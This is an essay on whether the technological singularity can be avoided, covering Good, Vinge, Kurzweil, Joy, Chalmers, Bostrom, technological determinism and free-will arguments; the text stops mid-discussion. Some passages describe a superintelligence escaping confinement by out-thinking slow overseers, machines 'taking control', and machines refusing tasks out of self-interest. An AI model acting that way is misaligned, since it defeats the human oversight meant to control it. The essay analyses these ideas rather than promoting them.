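# Can the technological singularity be avoided? Inevitability, political resistance and the point of no return

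## What the singularity is and what avoiding it would mean

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical progress, and human affairs change in ways nobody can predict. In most versions, computers become better than people at research, including research on computers, and progress then becomes too fast for people to follow. Some writers look forward to this, and others think it could end the human species. Many on both sides have held that nobody can prevent it. Whether they are right depends on what the singularity is and what would count as avoiding it, and people often use the word to mean different things.

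Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, used the term "singularity" in two ways within half a year. In July 2026 he said that the singularity had arrived, meaning that AI could now improve itself, according to ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), which also pointed out that the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

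### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

*The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, traces the history of the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann then applied it to history, in a conversation that a colleague recalled in 1958. He said that technology was speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress at a faster pace.

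The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

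Later writers call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that is superhuman only at chess is not a superintelligence. The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Good (1962) had already described this loop as building a machine with the abilities of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it is made, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine.

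Good's argument needs a further premise about how soon each improvement follows the last, so he was too quick to say that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as capable as the one before. If the first takes a year to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the infinite series of redesigns takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years. That would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, though no physical process could complete it. If every redesign takes a full year, capability doubles annually, which is very fast, but it never becomes infinite. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, capability may level off, and much of the dispute about recursive self-improvement is about this possibility. By the time the philosopher David Chalmers wrote *The Singularity*, people often used the word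 to mean the intelligence explosion itself.

Good did not want to avoid any of this. The 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but admitted that its value might be negative because it could make the human race redundant.

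The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge put dates on the idea. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress so much that we would reach "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge compared this change to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would outpace people in a similar way. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, which proved wrong. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Four years of that window remain, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that AI is already speeding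 up research.

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. The argument rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, by which the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. On that basis, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade is counted at the rate it ends with, ten decades give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Growth rates stay finite throughout in Kurzweil's account, and the change looks like a rupture only to people who have not merged with their machines. Kurzweil expected most people to merge. The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* gives 2045 as the date when human brains will be connected to AI.

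In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) found three ingredients common to such accounts: acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. The discontinuity is the one that critics can reject while accepting the other two. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts that progress accelerates and that minds beyond the human will emerge, but sees no reason to rank this above earlier leaps in the complexity of the cosmos.

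Vinge's definition is the most useful for asking whether the singularity can be avoided. Unlike definitions based on a general acceleration of all technology, it names a specific cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, that people could in principle choose not to bring about.

### Four things "avoid" can mean

In a section of his 1993 essay headed "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?", Vinge first considered that the singularity might never happen, because machine intelligence might be impossible or far harder than it looked. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the computers of the day fell short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because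 people would fail to automate the design work. AI is now used in AI research, which is evidence against such a failure but doesn't rule it out.

The singularity could also **never** happen because people decide to prevent it. That would take a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, that covered every country and did not lapse. The best evidence on whether people can manage this comes from technologies that states have given up and those they tried and failed to give up.

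**Delay** is a more modest goal. A halt that lasts fifteen years and then breaks down still postpones the singularity by about fifteen years, which may matter a great deal to people alive at the time and to anyone working on how to control the machines. Deliberate delay is easily confused with a forecast that the singularity will arrive late. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years off. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. They disagree about how hard the problem is. If Quiggin is right, people will have more time, but not because anyone avoided the singularity. Deliberate delay depends on whether rivals can hold back together, and the evidence on this comes from game theory, laboratory experiments on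 races and the long attempt to limit global warming.

**Steering** accepts that the singularity may come and tries to affect how, usually by pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that people can test each advance and correct what goes wrong. Vinge denied that anyone could prevent the singularity, but he thought the people who set it off have some freedom over the initial conditions, though it may not be clear which choices are right. How AI companies behave under competition and what voters and governments ask of them bear most directly on this sense of "avoiding" the singularity.

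**Another form** of singularity could come from enhanced humans. Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that "wakes up" by itself, large networks together with their users, very close links between person and machine, and biological improvement of the human mind. Eden treats machine superintelligence and enhanced humanity as two different singularities that public debate constantly confuses. Choosing enhancement over machine superintelligence would avoid rule by machines but not the singularity as Vinge defines it, since a greater intelligence would still drive progress. It may not be safer either. Vinge had hoped it would be but came to doubt it, because enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" and people have an evolved readiness for deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack. Very little of the later evidence concerns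 this route.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still give opposite answers about whether the singularity can be avoided, because they may take "avoided" to mean different things. Someone who thinks a permanent worldwide ban is hopeless but a ten-year slowdown is quite feasible will say "no" if it means the ban and "yes" if it means the slowdown.

### Two kinds of inevitability

"Inevitable" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe something that will happen regardless of what people do, or something predictable that people could still prevent. On the evening before a holiday weekend, night will fall on the main road out of a large city whatever the drivers do. A traffic jam is almost as predictable to anyone who has made the trip before, but it results from drivers' choices. It would not form if enough of them left at noon, or if the city charged a steep toll between five and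 eight.

An outcome is unconditionally inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone chooses, as nightfall will. It is conditionally inevitable if it will happen because of how people and states can be expected to choose, as with a rush-hour traffic jam. Conditionally inevitable outcomes can still be very hard to prevent. One driver who stays at home doesn't stop the jam, and each driver may have good reason to leave at six. Only facts about nature can refute a claim of unconditional inevitability, while a conditional claim can fail because people change the incentives or reach an agreement.

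Vinge's claim that the singularity is inevitable is conditional, since it rests on human competitiveness. Kurzweil sometimes presents technology as a trend that runs by itself, and sometimes appeals to what firms and nations would lose by not developing it. But even his curve of accelerating returns reflects what people have so far chosen to build. Nothing in Good, Vinge or Kurzweil shows that a superintelligence would arrive if everyone capable of building one declined to.

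### From Butler to Joy

The question is older than the computer. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors. He expected machines to become to people what people are to horses and dogs, and probably to treat people kindly. He thought it was only a matter of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world".

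In his letter, Butler proposed that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against" machines and that every one be destroyed, without exception. He argued that any objection that this is impossible "at once proves that the mischief is already done", and that people have created beings they no longer have the power to destroy.

The tone is playful (Butler imagines the courtship of steam engines), but the reasoning has endured. It has a gap, because people who cannot give up all the machines they depend on may still be able to refuse to build a particular new one. Butler also noticed that people still had an advantage over machines, which could not reproduce without human help. Recursive self-improvement would remove much of that dependence. By 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought that once machine thinking had started it would soon outstrip human powers, and that "we should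 have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of such ideas.

Bill Joy, a co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known proposal for refusing to develop dangerous technologies, after a 1998 meeting with Kurzweil left him alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves. They also need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Joy considered and rejected defensive shields and the settlement of space. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit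 of certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Joy concluded that it was not yet too late, but that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching".

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within the year in *Promise and Peril*. Kurzweil accepted the dangers, and had helped to bring them to Joy's attention, but disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil argued that abandoning whole fields would deny treatment to millions of sick people, be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible would have the expertise. Kurzweil did favour "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate itself in the natural environment.

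The economic objection is strongest against a country or company that abstains alone, and much weaker if all abstain together. The objection about secret work is harder to answer, and Joy's own premises strengthen it, because a technology that needs no large facilities is difficult to police. Joy partly conceded this, acknowledging that verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted kind, and that it would require an unprecedented loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. How far this second objection applies to AI depends on how much visible equipment the most capable systems need.

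Neither of them proposed giving up recursive self-improvement. Altman came close in December 2026. On the podcast that Sanders reported, he described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", doubted that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and called for limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He didn't think the limits needed to last forever, because people would get smarter too.

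## The argument that it cannot be avoided, and the replies

Vinge made the case for inevitability in three sentences of the 1993 essay. If the singularity can happen, it will. Progress towards it would go on even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

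1. Machines with greater-than-human intelligence are technically possible, and a series of advances in automation leads to them.
2. Each advance gives a competitive advantage to whoever makes it.
3. If an advance would give somebody a large enough advantage, somebody will make it, whoever else forbids it.
4. Therefore somebody will make every advance in the series, and a ban changes only who does.

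According to this argument, a singularity could happen without anyone wanting it. A bank pays for better fraud detection, an army for faster targeting and a film studio for cheaper animation, and each purchase brings a singularity one step closer. There may be no step at which the danger is clear enough for people to refuse.

Vinge used the same reasoning against attempts to control the machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and examine their results safely. Vinge replied by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one of the masters' days, the prisoner would have about 2,700 years to plan an escape. Vinge also distrusted rules built into the machine's mind, because he thought rules strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition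 would favour the more dangerous model.

Vinge concedes that people can still set the initial conditions, much as a small nudge can determine where an avalanche starts. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from competition. If competition favours unrestricted machines over restricted ones, it also works against setting the initial conditions carefully. Vinge must therefore have thought that competition leaves people some freedom to act, and if they can use that freedom to steer the singularity, they might also be able to use it to delay it.

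### How it could fail with nobody stopping it

The first premise may be false. In the simplest case, which Vinge considered, hardware would level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers on which nothing ever "woke up". This would look like a golden age, though progress would end.

In 2010, Chalmers gave a fuller list of ways a singularity could fail to happen. He argued that it needs three things. First, some ability must amplify itself, so that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at building systems that have it. Second, gains in that ability must go along with gains in others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Third, somebody must use the ability.

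Self-amplification could fail because human intelligence is already near the ceiling, though Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just there. People might also be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves. Chalmers took diminishing returns more seriously. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers thought the first pattern more plausible, because small differences in design ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. He gave the example of Turing, who could design a computer when an average person would design nothing of importance.

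Improvement in one ability also might not carry over to others. For example, machines might become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at solving social problems. Chalmers expected abilities to be linked closely enough to make any intelligence explosion interesting, but he called the extent of the link an open question.

Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational: a nuclear war could destroy the necessary industry, or energy and money could run short, just as most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. Others are motivational. As the singularity came closer, most people might not want to go on, or they might stop others by legal, financial or military means. The machines might also be unwilling, because people designed them that way or because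 they judged that building successors was against their own interests.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any, and he doubted that active prevention could last indefinitely. But every step of his argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". One of the most careful arguments for the singularity therefore leaves open whether people will refuse to bring it about, a question Vinge claimed to have settled.

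### Completion and simultaneous invention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, made a broader claim about technology in general. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If greater-than-human intelligence is one of those capabilities, the conjecture implies that people will eventually have it unless science and technology as a whole come to a stop.

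His reason is that neglected technologies get easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve. Eventually a tiny effort is enough, or somebody reaches the same capability by another route. Those enforcing a ban on one technology would therefore have to detect smaller and smaller efforts over the decades.

Bostrom pointed out two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though the rest of science carried on. A permanent halt to superintelligence alone would be an example of the second, so anyone who believes such a halt could last has to reject the conjecture. The conjecture is no evidence against them, so the case against them has to rest on Bostrom's point about neglected technologies and on history.

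The conjecture is also weaker than Vinge's claim. It gives no date, so a delay of three hundred years would be consistent with it. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on small clay figures but built no carts because they had no draught animals.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (October 2025) made a more aggressive version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that people discover, rather than design, the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on one another. They likened humanity less to a ship's captain than to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

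Their main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries were exceptions that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies, although their populations had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

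These cases show that no particular inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would have invented it. But the cases are much weaker evidence about whether bans work, because nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray. The sample is also skewed, because a list of simultaneous inventions cannot include technologies that nobody developed.

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas are close substitutes, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite efforts to contain them. Cloning, they argue, would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage, and only one generation has passed since it became feasible. Their narrower claim is that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming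 economic or military advantages. This makes a technology inevitable only under that condition, so it doesn't support their statement that humanity will develop the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". The claim also concerns the automation of human jobs, not superintelligence, though AI research is itself a job, and automating it would begin recursive self-improvement.

The three came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and founded Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the company, Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor. The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Their commercial interest does not refute the argument, but the advertisement implies that full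 automation can be delayed, because if hiring engineers can bring it forward, declining to hire them can put it off. Barnett and colleagues accept this, and write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. Anyone who would be satisfied with a delay can therefore agree with most of the essay and still conclude that automation should be slowed.

### When technological determinism is true

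Mechanize's position is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote a doctoral thesis and a 2015 paper on the subject, described its history in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He was then director of frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind. Some writers of the mid-twentieth century treated technology almost as an agent. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", in which people serve as cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, by which he meant roughly the rule of whatever works best, and which in his account people choose under pressure.

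Langdon Winner is often grouped with them, but he left more room for choice than the title of his book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) suggests. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes a passage in which Winner compares innovations to laws or the founding of a state, because they set a framework that lasts. People have the most freedom before a technology spreads. Afterwards, equipment, investment and habit fix the early choices in place, and "the original flexibility vanishes".

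The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for a similar effect, in which a large technical system becomes harder to change as more money is invested in it. American cities that spread out to suit the car, for example, are now hard to rebuild for walking. If Winner and Hughes are right, inevitability is a matter of degree and increases with investment, so a proposal to stop that is feasible in one decade could be hopeless two decades later.

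From the 1980s many historians and sociologists rejected determinism. They studied how particular technologies came about and found that people with ideas, interests and rival plans had shaped them, rather than any autonomous force. Many of those plans led nowhere. The bicycle's design, for example, was not settled in advance. This approach, known as the social shaping or social construction of technology, provides good evidence that people can steer how a technology develops. It provides weaker evidence that they can choose not to develop it at all, since the bicycle example shows only that a different design was possible.

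Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depended on the scale at which they worked. Those who studied meetings and workshops found human choice, while those who looked at centuries found trends that nobody seemed to control. He thought both could be right, and to explain how, he imagined a science of waves in which one group studies wind and another studies thrown stones. Both groups laugh at a colleague who reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The pattern is real, even though the colleague can't explain how the Moon moves water.

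Dafoe's equivalent of gravity for technology is competition. Critics of determinism often said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a useful technology until a rival adopts it, but then it must follow or risk losing its resources to the rival. Wars are rare, but people anticipate them, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. Dafoe's main case is Japan, which gave up firearms for some two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853. He took a milder case from Hughes: Britain kept small local electricity systems, which suited its local democracy, until their cost became excessive in wartime and it moved to a national grid.

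Dafoe's theory is the best support for Vinge's third premise because it supplies a mechanism and the conditions under which it operates: there must be rivals, the technology must give them a real advantage, and they must be able to reach those who abstain. Japan could abstain for a long time because the sea protected it. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined in the modern era, which weakens the pressure. In the same interview he said that a globally coordinated humanity could deploy AI only as far as was safe. His theory therefore counts heavily against a country abstaining alone while its rivals go ahead, but it has little bearing on a world in which the rivals abstain together. Whether they could do so is a question for game theory.

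In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago rejects total determinism on different grounds. He argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Dafoe supported such efforts but thought them harder than they sound. Somebody has to find two technically feasible paths, when businesses are already searching hard for even one, and then predict where each will lead. Much of the effort may also be wasted on things the market would have supplied anyway. Even if it succeeds, reordering changes the world in which superintelligence arrives but does not prevent its arrival.

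### Inevitability as a story

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, published *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in Noema magazine in December 2025. He argues that companies and their allies manufacture the inevitability of superintelligence through choices about funding, attention and legitimacy. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". In his view, they benefit because people who believe superintelligence is inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the decision to those already building it.

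He also describes how the prediction could become self-fulfilling. Investors put in money because superintelligence seems near. Researchers join the companies because the field's future seems to lie there, and other kinds of AI research lose people and funds. Governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. Each decision speeds up the work, and faster progress makes the prediction look more credible. Dotson (2015), building on Winner, had made a related complaint about Silicon Valley's slogan of "permissionless innovation", arguing that the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable is undemocratic in its effects because it removes them from public decision.

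Knowing who benefits from the claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Vinge had no AI company in 1993 and was frightened by what he predicted. Dafoe replied to such critics that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of which changes will be hard to make, or they will waste their effort. That is fair, though it assumes that the difficulty stays the same whatever people believe about it.

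O'Sullivan's feedback loop is a better argument than his point about motives, because it challenges that assumption. Part of the pressure on each competitor comes from what it believes about the others. He mentions the familiar reasoning that if one company or country slows down, a less careful one will get there first. If everyone believes this, everyone hurries, and each can point to the others as proof. The pressure may still be real, and a critic who exposes the loop might not dispel it, because a company that stopped believing in the race would still face rivals that believed in it. Several competitors would have to change their beliefs at once, and each would need some way to see that the others had done so.

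### From "someone would gain" to "someone will"

Many people would gain by robbing a bank, but very few do it because police and prisons deter them. Chalmers wrote in a footnote that someone who is able to do a thing will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. Vinge's second premise supplies a motive, but it doesn't address whether those with the motive also have the money, equipment and skilled staff, or whether the penalty for trying outweighs the reward. Governments can affect all of these.

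Competitive advantage is a less secure motive than it looks. Vinge thought that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, and that nobody could confine it. If he was right, whoever builds the first one will gain little from it, or will gain only briefly, so competitive advantage explains the earlier steps but not the last one, building the machine itself.

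His argument can still hold if the builders do not recognise the last step. Vinge expected this, and imagined the researchers protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". It can also hold if they wrongly believe that they will stay in control, or if they fear a rival's machine more than their own. But evidence can change these beliefs. A government would have no reason to race for a machine that it was sure would obey nobody, though it might race anyway if it thought this only fairly likely.

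Someone still robs a bank every year because there are many possible robbers and one is enough. The claim that "someone will" build a superintelligence despite a ban also depends on how many groups could do it. Suppose that *n* groups are able to, and each has an independent chance *p* of defying the ban while it is in force. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance that the ban fails is 23 per cent with five groups, 64 per cent with twenty, and more than 99 per cent with a hundred. Real groups are not independent, since inspections would lower the chance for all of them together and one known violation would raise it for the rest. Even so, the difference between five groups and a hundred is large enough to determine whether Vinge is right.

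It therefore matters a lot whether the work needs a few large projects or many small ones. Large projects are also easier to see, so the few groups that could defy a ban would run a higher risk of being caught. One of Mechanize's own examples suggests that the work needs large projects. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023, became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. Barnett and colleagues offer this short gap as proof that invention quickly follows opportunity. But when a technology has to wait for so much hardware, very few organisations can build it at first.

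Dafoe's account of neural networks, the type of program behind current AI, suggests that this does not last. The basic method of training them existed long before it had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough, he said, "any PhD student can experiment", and it becomes unlikely that everyone will miss the breakthrough. A dangerous kind of AI might likewise be beyond everyone at first, then within reach of a few rich organisations, and later of thousands of people. A ban has its best chance while only those few organisations can build it. That period will be long if the most capable systems keep needing more hardware than a small group can buy or hide, and short if researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less.

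## What the question assumes about free will

The question of whether the singularity can be avoided assumes much less than free will in the strongest sense. But the number of groups that could defy a ban matters only if those groups, and the governments trying to stop them, have some choice about what they do. Someone who doubts that anybody has free will may therefore think that whether the singularity happens was settled long ago.

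Saying that people can avoid the singularity means that whether it happens depends on what they decide. If enough of the right people decided to prevent it, it would not happen, or it would happen later. Their resistance has to make the singularity less likely, but not necessarily unlikely. If resistance lowered the chance from 95 per cent to 85, the singularity would still be likely, but the chance of avoiding it would triple, from 5 per cent to 15.

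This kind of dependence is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. A choice with earlier causes still has effects. A chess program is deterministic, yet its move depends on its calculation, and a different calculation would have produced a different move. Many people nevertheless take determinism to mean that choices make no difference. In 1770 the philosopher Baron d'Holbach compared a person to a swimmer carried along by the current, who feels free because he sometimes consents to go with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers on both sides of the free will debate widely agree that it is a mistake to infer from determinism that choices make no difference.

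Fatalism is the belief that deliberating and acting make no difference to what happens. It does not follow from determinism, and only fatalism would make resistance pointless.

### The Idle Argument

The best-known argument for doing nothing appears in Cicero's *de Fato*, written in 44 BC. Greek philosophers called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would stay idle for life. It goes as follows:

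1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. Therefore calling a doctor is pointless.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He accepted that some fated events are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But other fated events depend on something else happening. Laius could not father Oedipus without sleeping with his wife, and Milo could not compete at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", meaning that fate brings them about only together with the actions that lead to them. A patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor, in which case the first premise is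 false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism calls this reply exactly right.

"If the singularity is coming, resisting is pointless" has the same flaw. Perhaps the singularity is coming, but only because too few people will resist it. A forecast can be correct because of what people go on to do, without forcing them to do it. Chrysippus's distinction is close to the one between unconditional and conditional inevitability. Anyone who calls resistance pointless has to show that the singularity is more like the day of Socrates's death than the birth of Oedipus. That takes evidence about what would happen if people resisted, and a forecast doesn't provide it, however confident the forecaster is.

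The story of Oedipus also suggests that resistance could make things worse. An oracle warned Laius that his son would kill him, so he had the baby abandoned, and the grown Oedipus killed Laius without knowing he was his father. Kurzweil raises a similar worry when he warns that a ban would drive research underground. This is a reason to choose the form of resistance carefully, but it can't also be an argument that resistance changes nothing.

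A version of the argument that leaves out fate is harder to fault. Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, considers someone deciding whether to go to a shelter during an air raid. If you are going to be killed, the argument goes, precautions are useless, and if you are not, they are unnecessary, so you are better off staying where you are. According to the encyclopedia's entry on fatalism, it isn't clear exactly where arguments of this kind go wrong.

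One plausible flaw in the argument is that it sorts people by whether they will survive, even though survival depends partly on whether they take shelter. Suppose that one person in ten dies above ground and one in a hundred dies in a shelter. If a thousand people take shelter, about ten die instead of a hundred. The precaution may look unnecessary to all 990 survivors, but about 90 of them are alive because of it. Similarly, someone might argue that campaigning against superintelligence is futile if companies are going to build it and unnecessary if they aren't. This overlooks the possibility that they don't build it because of the campaign.

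Chrysippus's reply shows that calling the doctor can be worthwhile, but not that the patient is free to call one. The sceptic Carneades objected that if earlier causes bind everything together, nothing is in our power. Since he thought it obvious that some things are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate.

### Avoiding things in a deterministic world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite view in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), arguing that people could avoid things even if determinism were true. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in the 1960s. It is played on a grid of cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, unchanged if exactly two were, and off otherwise. The starting pattern fixes everything that follows. Yet some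 patterns last much longer than others because they deflect or repair damage. An "eater", for example, can destroy a "glider", a five-cell pattern that travels across the grid, and then regain its shape.

Dennett argued that some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harm. Whatever is avoided is avoidable, and "inevitable" just means "unavoidable", so determinism does not make everything inevitable. One might object that nothing that was really going to happen is ever avoided in such a world. Dennett replied that this is also true of ordinary avoiding. If a baseball is flying at your face and you duck, it was "never really going to" hit you, because you saw it and ducked.

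In an interview for Times Higher Education's *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells*, Dennett added that predictability makes more things avoidable, because people who foresee an outcome can act to prevent it. If so, a believable prediction of the singularity would help anyone who wants to stop it.

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, argued that Dennett had proved too little. Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out free will, claim only that whatever happens is inevitable. In Dennett's example the blow from the baseball didn't happen, so incompatibilists can agree that it was avoidable. The dispute is about whether people could have avoided the singularity if it does arrive.

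Dennett needs a looser sense of "could" to say yes. He uses the example of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and asked whether he could have holed it. If determinism is true and every detail had been the same, Austin would have missed again. He might have holed it in slightly different conditions, and Dennett thought that this is what people normally want to know. Steward argues that the looser sense supports only a heavily qualified version of Dennett's conclusion. It is still the sense that matters for policy. Engineers who ask whether a collapsed bridge could have stayed up want to know whether a change, such as a thicker beam, would have prevented the collapse.

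The strongest incompatibilist reply is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. Under determinism, every action results from the laws of nature and events long before anyone now alive was born. Nobody has any say over those events or laws, so nothing we do would be up to us.

The version that philosophers have examined most closely depends on the rule that if nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether a second fact follows from it, then nobody has a choice about the second. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the Sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether the explosion would end life on Earth, then nobody has a choice about life on Earth ending.

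In 1996 McKay and Johnson showed that the rule fails, using the example of a fair coin that nobody tosses. Nobody has a choice about the coin not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. The rule then implies that nobody has a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails, but anybody could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted this and repaired the argument with a stricter definition, under which nobody has a choice about a fact only if nobody can do anything that might make it false.

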